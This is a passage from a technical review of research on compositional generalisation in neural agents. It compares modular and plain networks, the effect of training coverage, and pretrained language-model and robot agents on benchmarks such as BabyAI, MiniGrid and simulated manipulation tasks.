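In TranSGrid, Qi and colleagues' own test, a network receives two 6 by 6 boards of digits and must produce a sequence of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turns one into the other. The moves interact, so a later one can undo or hide an earlier one. They trained seven Transformers on 30 million examples. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 80% of an ordinary held-out test set but 55% of the problems built around such interactions, and 16% of the hardest third. The gap remained for sequences no longer than those in training.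 It nearly vanished when they limited the interactions between moves or gave the model all but the last move. They tested no modular networks, so it is unknown whether modules would narrow the gap.

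## Can ordinary networks do as well with broader training?

On gSCAN, a Transformer without modules handled new pairings of colour and shape once it had enough demonstrations. Agents that learn from reward can generalise in a similar way. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) used the same plain network throughout and varied its training experience.

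### The same network in different worlds

Three convolutional layers process the image, and an LSTM reads the instruction. Both outputs go into a second LSTM with 128 units, which picks the action. The network has no modules, no attention and no separate vectors for objects.

The main environment is a simulated 3D room, which the agent sees in first person. In one experiment, the agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the others for the first time, it succeeded almost every time. In another, it learned to lift all the objects and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining ones in the right place more than 90% of the time. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting in this simulator hardly depends on an object's shape, so a general lifting skill is easier to learn there than in a real room.

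Negation was harder. The agent had to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects. It trained on positive instructions for every object, but on negative ones for only 6, 40 or 100 of them.

| Objects with negative instructions in training | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on held-out negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

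Chance is 0.50, so the agent trained on six objects tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other training objects. Modular designs are supposed to prevent this phrase-by-phrase storage, but here the problem lessened when the same network was trained with a larger vocabulary.

The agent's viewpoint mattered too. Hill and colleagues repeated the putting task with ten objects, but the agent practised putting only three. It succeeded with the other seven 40% of the time in a grid world seen from above, 60% when its view of the grid was a 5 by 5 window centred on itself, and 63% in the 3D room. Control experiments showed that hiding part of the grid did not produce the gain by itself. Hill and colleagues think it helps that the agent always appears at the same place in its own view.

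Acting over time also helped networks generalise. One experiment compared two ways of training nearly the same network on instructions such as "find a red ball", with some colour and shape pairs held out. As a classifier, the network saw one still image and answered "left" or "right". As an agent, it walked to the object and saw it from many angles on the way. The classifier was right on 80% of the held-out pairs and the agent on all of them.

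These results suggest that gSCAN is unusually hard for an ordinary network, since the standard gSCAN model has neither a moving view nor new observations while it acts. A BabyAI agent has both, which may partly explain why a plain convolutional agent did so well on some of the BabyAI levels that Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues used.

Hill and colleagues say that their agent "in no way exhibits complete systematicity", and its success rates of 63% and 78% support this. Their experiments show that an ordinary network can generalise to new instructions. However, they did not train a modular agent for comparison, so the results do not show whether one would have needed less experience.

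### Filters that fit the tiles

In *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), León, Shanahan and Belardinelli instead varied the agents' convolutional layers and kept the training algorithm, fully connected layer and LSTM the same. Their later workshop paper, *Agent, Do You See It Now?*, summarises the main finding, and the 2020 paper contains the numbers.

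León and colleagues call a convolutional network weakly aligned with a grid world if the width of its filters and the distance they move at each step are factors of the tile size. Their MiniGrid tiles are 8 by 8 pixels, so a filter 4 pixels wide that moves 4 pixels at a time never straddles two tiles. If the tiles were 9 by 9 pixels, it would straddle two tiles at some positions. The network is strongly aligned if its output also has exactly one position per tile.

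A good score alone does not show that an agent follows instructions, because walking efficiently collects more reward than wandering. León and colleagues therefore used test maps with two objects, one that gives a reward and one that gives a penalty. Reliable instructions point to the rewarded object and deceptive instructions to the penalised one, so an agent that understands them should do well with reliable instructions and badly with deceptive ones. The researchers took a ratio of about two to one between these scores as evidence of systematic learning.

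These results are for held-out negations in MiniGrid, such as "an object different from the grey ball". The agents trained on positive instructions for all objects but on negations for only 6 or 20 of them. A random walk scores 1.

| Convolutional layers | 6 objects, reliable | 6 objects, deceptive | 20 objects, reliable | 20 objects, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (not aligned) | 3.02 | 2.97 | 5.05 | 0.20 |
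| Atari network (weakly aligned) | 2.83 | 0.44 | 2.77 | 0.34 |
| Purpose-built (strongly aligned) | 2.01 | 0.41 | 5.03 | 0.16 |
| Purpose-built, filters random and never trained | 1.61 | 0.75 | 2.16 | 0.98 |

Trained with six objects, the ResNet earned the most reward but scored the same whether or not the instruction was correct, so it was not following the instruction. Trained with 20 objects, it followed negations as well as the purpose-built network did. Either a better-suited architecture or more varied training could solve this problem.

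However, more varied training did not always make up for a poorly matched network. León and colleagues also used a Minecraft-inspired world with 9-pixel tiles and instructions given as pictures of objects. The Atari network does not fit these tiles, and it ignored the instructions after training on 6 objects (3.82 against 3.81) and on 20 (3.94 against 3.97). The strongly aligned network followed them in both cases.

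A strongly aligned network outputs one vector per tile, so each vector is a slot. This fits the suspicion that ICMO's advantage in BabyAI came from keeping a separate vector for each cell rather than from its learned rules. The random filters also suggest that the way pixels were grouped is what helped, because they generalised to most of the new instructions even though training never changed them.

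Results varied widely across the five training runs, so small differences in the table mean little. León and colleagues also picked each network's best weights using a separate set of validation objects. They think this explains why the ResNet succeeded with 20 objects, when Hill and colleagues' agent was right only 60% of the time after training on 40 negations. If they are right, choosing when to stop training can matter as much as changing the architecture.

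### Scaling up a plain network

Schug and colleagues found that hypernetworks generalised to new combinations of modules when two monolithic networks did not. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) later reached a more favourable view of monolithic networks in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They used the same kind of teacher, which builds each task from up to K of its M modules. The student was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers with no built-in divisions, and it received the input and a description of the task.

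Redhardt and colleagues found that success on held-out tasks rose with the number of training tasks, and that the number needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Success also rose with network size, which is surprising because a bigger network has more room to memorise each task separately. In the earlier study, by contrast, a modular student larger than its teacher had more trouble finding the teacher's modules.

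To explain why size need not lead to memorisation, Redhardt and colleagues proved that a multilayer perceptron can imitate the teacher to within an error ε using a number of neurons of order

1/√ε + M

The neuron count grows linearly with the number of modules M, while the number of tasks grows far faster. If each task uses three modules, going from 16 to 32 modules doubles the M term but raises the number of possible trios from 560 to 4,960. For large enough M, a network that memorises every task therefore needs far more neurons than one that exploits the shared structure.

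The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved when gradient descent finds them, and rely on experiments instead.

They also examined how the successful networks represent a task. A linear decoder, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of neuron activities, could recover which modules a held-out task used and how strongly. This worked for six ways of describing the task, with R² (the share of variation the decoder explains) between 0.90 and 0.99. In one of them, the network received only examples of the task's inputs and outputs. A linear decoder applied directly to these examples recovered nothing useful (R² of −0.23), but one applied to the network's third layer reached 0.90, so the network had inferred the task's parts from the examples.

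This finding weakens one argument for modules, because a monolithic network can keep the parts of a task separate in its activity without a separate set of weights for each. Across the experiments, how well these parts could be decoded from a network's activity also correlated closely with how well it generalised. When the network received a plain list of the task's modules, the input already contained this information, but networks that failed to generalise lost it in their deeper layers. Similarly, giving a network separate inputs for colour and type, as BabyAI does, doesn't guarantee that it will use them separately.

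Redhardt and colleagues repeated the experiments in a grid world where each task combines several preferences and the network must predict the best action. With 16 preferences in total and up to three per task, accuracy on held-out tasks was 92% when the task description was simple and 82% to 84% when it was scrambled. Of their tests, this is the closest to an agent with goals, but the network learned from labelled examples rather than from reward.

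### Which combinations, and how many

Scale helped only when the training tasks covered the space of tasks well enough. Redhardt and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training tasks, and students failed when one module was left out entirely or when the modules were split into two groups that never occurred together. Schug and colleagues had already identified the second cause of failure for modular students, and Redhardt and colleagues extended the proof to students of every kind. When no training task links the two groups, different teachers can produce exactly the same training data, so the data do not determine which teacher a student should match, even if the student is modular.

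Rare modules were also a problem. If a module appears in only one or two training tasks, the network can easily memorise those tasks without learning the module in general. Having a few very common modules did no harm.

In image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* compares training on more combinations with training on more images. The networks learned two attributes at once, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values. In training, each value appeared with k values of the other attribute. Setting n = 3 and k = 2 gives the same two-thirds coverage as the BabyAI split. In this setting, a ResNet was almost perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy at recognising handwritten digits dropped by around 78% when the pairing of digit and colour was new. Accuracy on new combinations improved when n or k increased.

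Quadrupling the number of images barely helped, and accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on new combinations. But that experiment used n = 3 and k = 1, so every colour came with exactly one shape. A network that used colour to predict shape would never have made a mistake in training, even with more images of the same three combinations. The result is solid for this case, but it is little evidence of whether extra images help when each colour comes with several shapes.

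The study found that networks relied on misleading cues when training covered less than about a tenth of the combinations. With 25% to 75% coverage, a decoder could identify both colour and shape from the learned features, but the networks were right on only 60% to 80% of new combinations. Above 75%, the representation of an object was close to the sum of a colour part and a shape part, and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets. These accuracy figures are optimistic because the study used the test combinations to pick each network's best training checkpoint.

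### The size of the vocabulary

An experiment with a simulated robot suggests that generalisation depends on more than the share of combinations covered in training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained a wheeled robot with an arm to follow three-word commands such as "push red pillar". The robot earned a reward for success and another for reaching situations that were new to it. In each condition, it trained on a third of the possible commands.

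| Verbs × colours × shapes | Possible commands | Trained commands | Success on unlearned commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 × 5 | 180 | 60 | 85.1% |
| 4 × 4 × 3 | 48 | 16 | 29% |

The robot had similarly high success on the trained commands with both vocabularies, but the small vocabulary prevented it from generalising. Each verb appeared in an average of ten training commands with the large vocabulary and only four with the small one. Memorising 16 commands is also easier than memorising 60.

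By the simple counting argument, 16 commands should have been more than enough, because 11 words leave only nine quantities to determine. The robot still scored 29%, so a trained network can fall far short of what its data would allow.

The comparison shrinks the vocabulary and the number of trained commands together, so it can't separate their effects, and it includes no modular network. The robot also received spoken feedback naming whatever goal it had just achieved, even if the command was different, so it may have heard some of the unlearned commands during training, but only as feedback. Without the curiosity rewards, success on unlearned commands was 41% after 60,000 rounds of training and 80.8% after 120,000, so some low scores in such studies may reflect training that stopped too early.

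### Sixteen tasks out of 64

Covering more combinations is expensive for a physical robot, because a person may have to demonstrate each one. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) looks for the smallest set of tasks that is enough. It treats an instruction l as a list of parts, for instance an object, a container and a button. Let p be the distribution of the training data and q that of the test data, l_i one part of the instruction and l_−i the other parts. The context z is what the robot observes, and a is its action. If the loss never exceeds M, the gap Δ between test loss and training loss satisfies

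|Δ| ≤ M × ( ‖q(l_i) − p(l_i)‖ + E‖q(l_−i | l_i) − p(l_−i | l_i)‖ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖ )

The double bars add up the differences between two distributions, giving 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. E is an average over the training instructions. The terms have the following meanings:

- Marginal instruction shift. Some objects or buttons are more or less common in the test than in training, or missing from training altogether.
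- Instruction-compositional shift. Familiar parts occur in unfamiliar company, as when the blue button has always followed the red cube.
- Context-action shift. The robot finds itself in situations that it did not meet in training, or that call for different actions.

A stage-wise modular policy receives only the current part of the instruction. Its loss does not depend on the other parts, so the second term disappears from the bound. The third term remains, but it is conditioned only on the current part.

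The bound is more useful for listing possible causes of the gap than for predicting its size. The loss lies between 0 and M, so the gap can never exceed M, and a bound above M gives no information. For example, if all 64 combinations of four objects, four containers and four buttons are equally likely at test time, and training includes only four of them, in which each object has its own container and button, the second term is 1.875. With a well-chosen set of 16, it is still 1.5. The bound is uninformative in both cases, although the robot performed very differently in them.

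In the experiments, a Transformer learned from a motion planner's demonstrations to make a simulated robot arm put an object into a container and then press a button. With four objects, four containers and four buttons, there are 64 tasks and 48 different pairs of parts (16 of object and container, 16 of object and button, and 16 of container and button). Each task includes three pairs, so covering all 48 takes at least 16 tasks. One way to choose the 16 is to number the options of each kind from 0 to 3 and let the button's number be the sum of the other two, minus 4 if the sum is 4 or more.

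After training on such a set of 16 tasks, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the 48 held-out tasks. With all 64 tasks in training, it succeeded on 78.6% overall. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64, since each task had more demonstrations. With smaller training sets, the robot was more likely to succeed at a held-out task if more of that task's pairs had occurred in training.

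After training on the four matched tasks, the network succeeded on held-out tasks 0.4% of the time. One further demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised its success rate on the previously held-out tasks to 54.7%. The same number of demonstrations helped an untrained network much less. The four-task training had apparently taught the robot to grasp, place and press, but not to choose the right action for an unfamiliar instruction. The 54.7% is not a zero-shot result, however, because the robot had by then seen a demonstration of every task.

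The near-equal results of 78.2% and 78.6% may not carry over to less controlled conditions. When people provided the demonstrations, a policy trained on nine of 27 tasks succeeded 11.7% of the time on those tasks and 13.0% on the others, so it had no generalisation gap but rarely succeeded on either set.

### Why a stage-wise policy is not enough

To test modularity directly, the study used a tracker that always correctly identifies which stage the robot has reached and passes on only the relevant part of the instruction. On the object, container and button task, this modular policy did well on held-out tasks even when training covered few combinations, and it had a smaller generalisation gap than a policy that received the whole instruction.

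The result reversed on a second task, in which the robot had to put one object into a container and then a second object into a different container. The instruction named both objects and the second object's container, and the robot could choose any other container for the first object. During the first stage, the modular policy received only the name of the first object. Its input did not identify the container to keep free, and more training could not have fixed this. The policy with the full instruction put the first object in the second object's container much less often, provided that training covered every pairing of first object and second object's container.

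The study gives two further reasons why modularity is insufficient. First, something has to identify the current stage, and in these experiments a hand-written program did this from the objects' exact positions. Second, earlier parts of an instruction still affect the situation the robot faces later, as with the box left in front of the door.

### The case for modules when coverage is thin

A supporter of modular designs can accept all of this and still argue that built-in structure matters most when training covers few combinations. Broad coverage may be unavailable, and the theory that favours modular networks is mainly about needing less data. Several of the experiments bear on this argument, but most of them reduce the number of demonstrations rather than the number of combinations covered. Spilsbury and Ilin's agent needed a fiftieth of the baselines' demonstrations, and Hein and Diepold's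 small network did well on 2% of gSCAN's data, but in both cases the split between trained and held-out combinations stayed the same.

Varying the network design and the variety of training combinations in the same experiment is a better test. León and colleagues' MiniGrid results fit the reply, because only the aligned networks handled new negations after training on six objects, and the unaligned ResNet caught up when trained on 20. Their other environment is a partial exception, since the unaligned Atari network never caught up there. Alignment is also a different bias from modularity. Redhardt and colleagues found that Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons, and they accept that architecture matters for data efficiency, but neither network was modular.

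The robot study is the most direct test. Its modular policy had the advantage when training coverage was thin, as long as the stages were independent. But a designer specified the stages, so the result does not show that learned modules, like those of ICMO, would help in the same way.

An ordinary network can also fail to generalise despite broad training. McCallum and colleagues' Transformer rarely found the yellow ball, although it had trained on every other combination of colour and type. Flawed demonstrations and feedback raised its success about fourfold, even though yellow balls were still missing from training, so its low success was not due to a lack of coverage.

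The BabyAI results don't settle whether ordinary networks could do as well with broader training, because Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues trained all their agents on 12 of the 18 colour-type descriptions. Training ICMO and the plain convolutional agent on 8, 12 and 16 descriptions would show whether ICMO's lead on ActionObjDoor grows as coverage gets thinner. Eight is the smallest number of descriptions that can link all six colours and three types together. With fewer, the training data would not reliably determine the correct behaviour on unseen descriptions, whatever the architecture.

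## Do pretrained agents still need a built-in modular structure?

Most of the agents discussed so far started from random weights and learned the meaning of "blue" from episodes in a small artificial world. A large language model is first pretrained to predict a vast amount of written text, so it has processed many sentences containing "blue ball" before anyone gives it a task. Pretraining therefore provides much of what Spilsbury and Ilin used sparse links between words and attributes to achieve.

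### What an experimenter can still hold out

Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues made "blue ball" a held-out goal by searching the training instructions for the phrase. This can't be done for a model pretrained on web text, because that text certainly contains the phrase and probably contains BabyAI's code and instruction templates too. An experimenter can still withhold a goal from further training, but success then shows only that the model did not need further training on that goal, not that it combined parts it had only seen separately.

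A stricter test needs material that pretraining is unlikely to have covered. Researchers can invent the parts, such as functions named with numbers. They can also test movement, since text contains little about how a particular gripper should approach a particular object, and they can list the demonstrations that a robot policy trained on.

### Language-model agents on BabyAI

BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models, includes five BabyAI tasks. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the model reads each observation as text, such as a key "1 step to the right and 2 steps forward", and scores 0 or 100 per episode. The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board* reports that GPT-4o, the best model overall in the original tests, scored 78% on BabyAI. GPT-4o had to choose individual moves such as turning left or going forward.

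Other studies make the task easier. In *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) let the model choose commands of the form "go to <object> <id>", "pickup <object> <id>" and "go through <door> <id>". One command can replace a series of turns and steps. The prompt also lists the currently available commands. If the instruction is "go to the blue ball" and the ball is in view, the agent mostly has to find the entry in the list that contains the same words, whereas a small network had to learn that connection from reward.

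The scores below come from studies with 90 test tasks. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) is a framework for training language-model agents with reinforcement learning, and *Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to leave out unneeded text.

| Study | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentGym-RL* | GPT-4o | 86.7% |
| *AgentGym-RL* | o3 | 94.4% |
| *AgentGym-RL* | 7-billion-parameter model after training | 96.7% |
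| Ning and colleagues | o3 | 78.5% |
| Ning and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, before and after training | 60.8%, 84.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after training | 58.8%, 93–95% |

The two scores for o3 differ by 16 points, so comparing models across papers is risky. Ning and colleagues allowed ten turns, which may partly explain the difference. They report 78.5%, but 78.5% of 90 tasks is not a whole number, so they may have averaged several runs or given partial credit. GPT-4o and o3 are well behind the frontier models of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

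None of the scores measures systematic generalisation. Wang and colleagues trained their model on 810 tasks and tested it on 90 from the same five families, and they describe no held-out combinations of words. The "AOD" family is probably the ActionObjDoor level, where the plain convolutional agent of Hashemi Dijujin and colleagues failed when given new descriptions. Wang and colleagues' model succeeded there in at least 96% of attempts after reinforcement learning, but the family has only five test tasks, and training may well have included the same descriptions. The model did worst at finding rooms, which is mainly a search task, and its success rate there never passed 79%.

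BABYAI-XGEN could be used to run the missing test, since it lets an experimenter choose which colour and type pairs appear in training. The test would be most informative if the agent acted through single moves and did not receive a list of commands that names the target.

### A bookmark and a pen

Controlling a robot is a harder test of whether an agent can use pretrained knowledge to choose its actions. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, which had no robot-specific training, on 26 household, shop and factory tasks with a simulated two-armed robot. The agent receives camera images and the robot's own position readings, and returns target positions for the grippers.

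In a pilot experiment, the task was to place a bookmark and then a pen onto the same open book, which is not one of the benchmark's standard tasks. The agent succeeded in all 10 trials without seeing a demonstration. Two robot policies trained on the benchmark's 6,600 demonstrations failed in all 10. One was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a pretrained image-and-text model further trained to output movements. The other was OpenWAM-α, which predicts future images along with actions.

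Placing the bookmark first earned half a point. The policies' mean scores were 0.40 and 0.35, so they apparently did this in eight and seven trials, respectively. They either stopped after placing the bookmark or went straight for the pen.

One of the two skills the policies failed to combine was unfamiliar. In the demonstrations, bookmarks go onto books, but pens only go into a holder or onto a ruler. The policies could have failed because of the new pairing, the new sequence or both. They stopped after placing the bookmark, as one would expect given that their demonstrations always ended there.

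Ten trials are enough to rule out chance for this instruction. The 95% intervals run from 69% to 100% for the agent and from 0% to 31% for each policy. But the pilot tested only one instruction, and another might have given a different result. The agent and the policies also differ in size, pretraining and how they control the robot, as well as in architecture. The pilot supports the claim that a large pretrained model can carry out a new sequence without robot training, but it provides no evidence for or against modules.

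The agent's results were weaker on the full benchmark, where it succeeded in 46.7% of 510 episodes, compared with 55.3% for OpenWAM-α. The agent did best on short tasks (73.2%) and poorly on long tasks (27.3%) and high-precision tasks (11.3%).

### How pretrained policies lose the instruction

Vision-language-action models also start from a model that knows the words, but pretraining alone does not solve the problem. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the robot data. A demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so a network can often predict the movement from the scene and ignore the words. The part that produces actions usually starts from random weights, which makes it prone to this shortcut, and its training signal can damage the language knowledge in the rest of the model.

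The proposed remedy is to train the action part without language first, so that it learns which movements suit which images. Language is added in a second stage, when the action part already has sensible movements to choose from.

Policies were tested in scenes where the objects had swapped places or the instruction named a different object. Two well-known policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded. π0.5 succeeded 11% of the time on average, but at most 1% of the time when the instruction changed. The best version of the new method averaged 27%, a large improvement, though it still failed most of the time.

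Xu and colleagues also compared their single network with CaP-X, a system in which a language model writes programs that call ready-made robot skills. They report a higher average success rate for the single network, and over the six tests with results for both, it averaged 32.5% against about 18% for CaP-X. But the whole lead comes from the two tests in one suite, where the network succeeded 62% of the time and CaP-X 12% to 14%. On the other four tests, CaP-X averaged 21% and the network 18%.

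### Planners that call controllers

The modules in RIMs and ICMO are parts of one network and get their roles from training. In a system like CaP-X, the modules are separate programs or models that exchange messages, and a designer decides what each one does. A typical example has a planner that breaks an instruction into subtasks and passes them to a controller.

Apart from the ALFWorld study described earlier, there is little evidence for modules inside pretrained agents, and most recent work puts the structure outside the network.

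Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave an unchanged language model a separate module that tracks what the model knows about the hidden parts of the environment. In BabyAI, the model can ask where an object is or request a map. In the household game, each object is at first equally likely to be in any possible container. When the agent searches one and finds nothing, the module sets its probability to zero and rescales the others, so with four containers, each remaining one rises from 25% to 33%. The module improved performance across the three text environments. Kumar and colleagues wrote the modules by hand from knowledge of each game to test whether such information is useful at all, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could learn one.

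Yao and colleagues tested a division between planner and controller by letting their agent call a robot policy as a tool. These are the success rates over all 26 tasks:

| Policy | Policy alone | Agent alone | Agent and policy | Better of the two on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 49.2% | 46.7% | 56.0% | 60.8% |

Each combination of agent and policy outperformed either one alone, mainly because the policy reacts faster than the agent. The agent gets new images only after a command finishes, typically after 48 simulation steps, while the policies revise their movements every 10 or 30 steps. On a task of folding a pair of glasses and closing their case, success rose from 20% to at least 80%.

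The last column shows what a perfect choice between agent and policy would have achieved on each task, and neither combination reached it. Yao and colleagues trace the shortfall to three problems at the interface between the agent and the policy.

- The agent did not delegate according to competence. On seven tasks where π0.5 alone succeeded in at most 10% of episodes, the agent still gave it 60% of the steps.
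- The agent could not pass on a subtask. It chose only how many steps the policy should run, and the policy always followed the full original instruction.
- Objects slipped after the handover. The agent often moved one arm without telling the other to keep its grip. A dropped object or similar disruption followed within two calls in 17% to 19% of these cases, about twice as often or more than when the agent made the same omission after its own commands.

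The lack of subtasks matters most for new combinations. The stage-wise robot policies described earlier had an advantage because they received only the current part of the instruction. A controller that always receives the whole instruction loses this advantage, even though the system has two modules. Yao and colleagues propose policies that accept subgoals and signal when they finish.

A division of labour also cannot supply a skill that none of its parts has. On the four high-precision tasks, the combinations succeeded 7.5% and 12.5% of the time, and using whichever of the agent and the two policies did best on each task would have raised success to only 30%.

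### Teaching one model the missing half

The same division can exist inside a single model without separate weights for each half. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) examined why Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, controls robots badly. Its plans had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its motion commands were correct, and it completed 8.3% of the tasks.

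The model was trained on 40 simple simulated tasks, such as stacking and moving objects, first on its own successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose to 74.0% on a benchmark that shares no tasks with the training set, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's 72.2%. The share of correct motion commands rose to 85%, while the plans hardly changed. In over 90% of scenes, the model chose the same objects, destination and order as before training.

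The trained model could also stand a test tube in a real rack and pass it between two arms in mid-air, although training included neither the objects nor any handovers. This reasonably counts as a new combination, because the movements came from simulation and the knowledge of racks came from pretraining.

However, a good deal of structure remained around the model. A separate vision system finds each object the model names and reports its position, height and orientation, much as BabyAI provides a ready-made description of every cell. A motion controller carries out the commands. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 29 of 30 real-world trials with this setup and in 11 of 30 with another. The setups differ in several ways, but a gap of 18 trials for the same model is larger than most differences between architectures in this literature.

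### Reusable parts from reinforcement learning

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, studied how training alone can separate skills. Their tasks apply numbered functions to strings of text, for example f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)). The 24 functions are the "skills", and ten patterns determine which earlier results go into the next step. The "modules" in the title are these reusable operations, and the method adds no modules to the network.

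The model first learned from worked solutions that each chained three functions, with no examples of a single function alone. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final string. This second stage improved performance by 43.7% on single functions and by an average of 40.3% on unseen combinations of two to eight steps (apparently percentage points). The gain was much smaller on combinations the model had already seen, so reinforcement learning did more than refine memorised solutions.

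Practising the parts separately was less effective. Starting from the same model, Kong and colleagues ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or chains of three, then tested unseen chains of four:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 4.8% |
| Then reinforcement on single functions | 14.8% |
| Then reinforcement on chains of three | 42.6% |

Their explanation is that chains teach how one operation's output becomes another's input. Their theory therefore requires training to include a valid example of every local connection that a new problem needs. Schug and colleagues have a similar condition, that tasks must link the modules to each other, so training still needs to cover the relevant connections when the modular architecture is dropped.

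When Kong and colleagues removed eight of the functions from reinforcement learning, adding them back in isolation did little for accuracy on longer chains, while adding chains that contained them restored much of it. Leaving four functions out of the worked solutions also lowered accuracy on unseen chains of three from 55% to 36%, even though reinforcement learning later covered all four.
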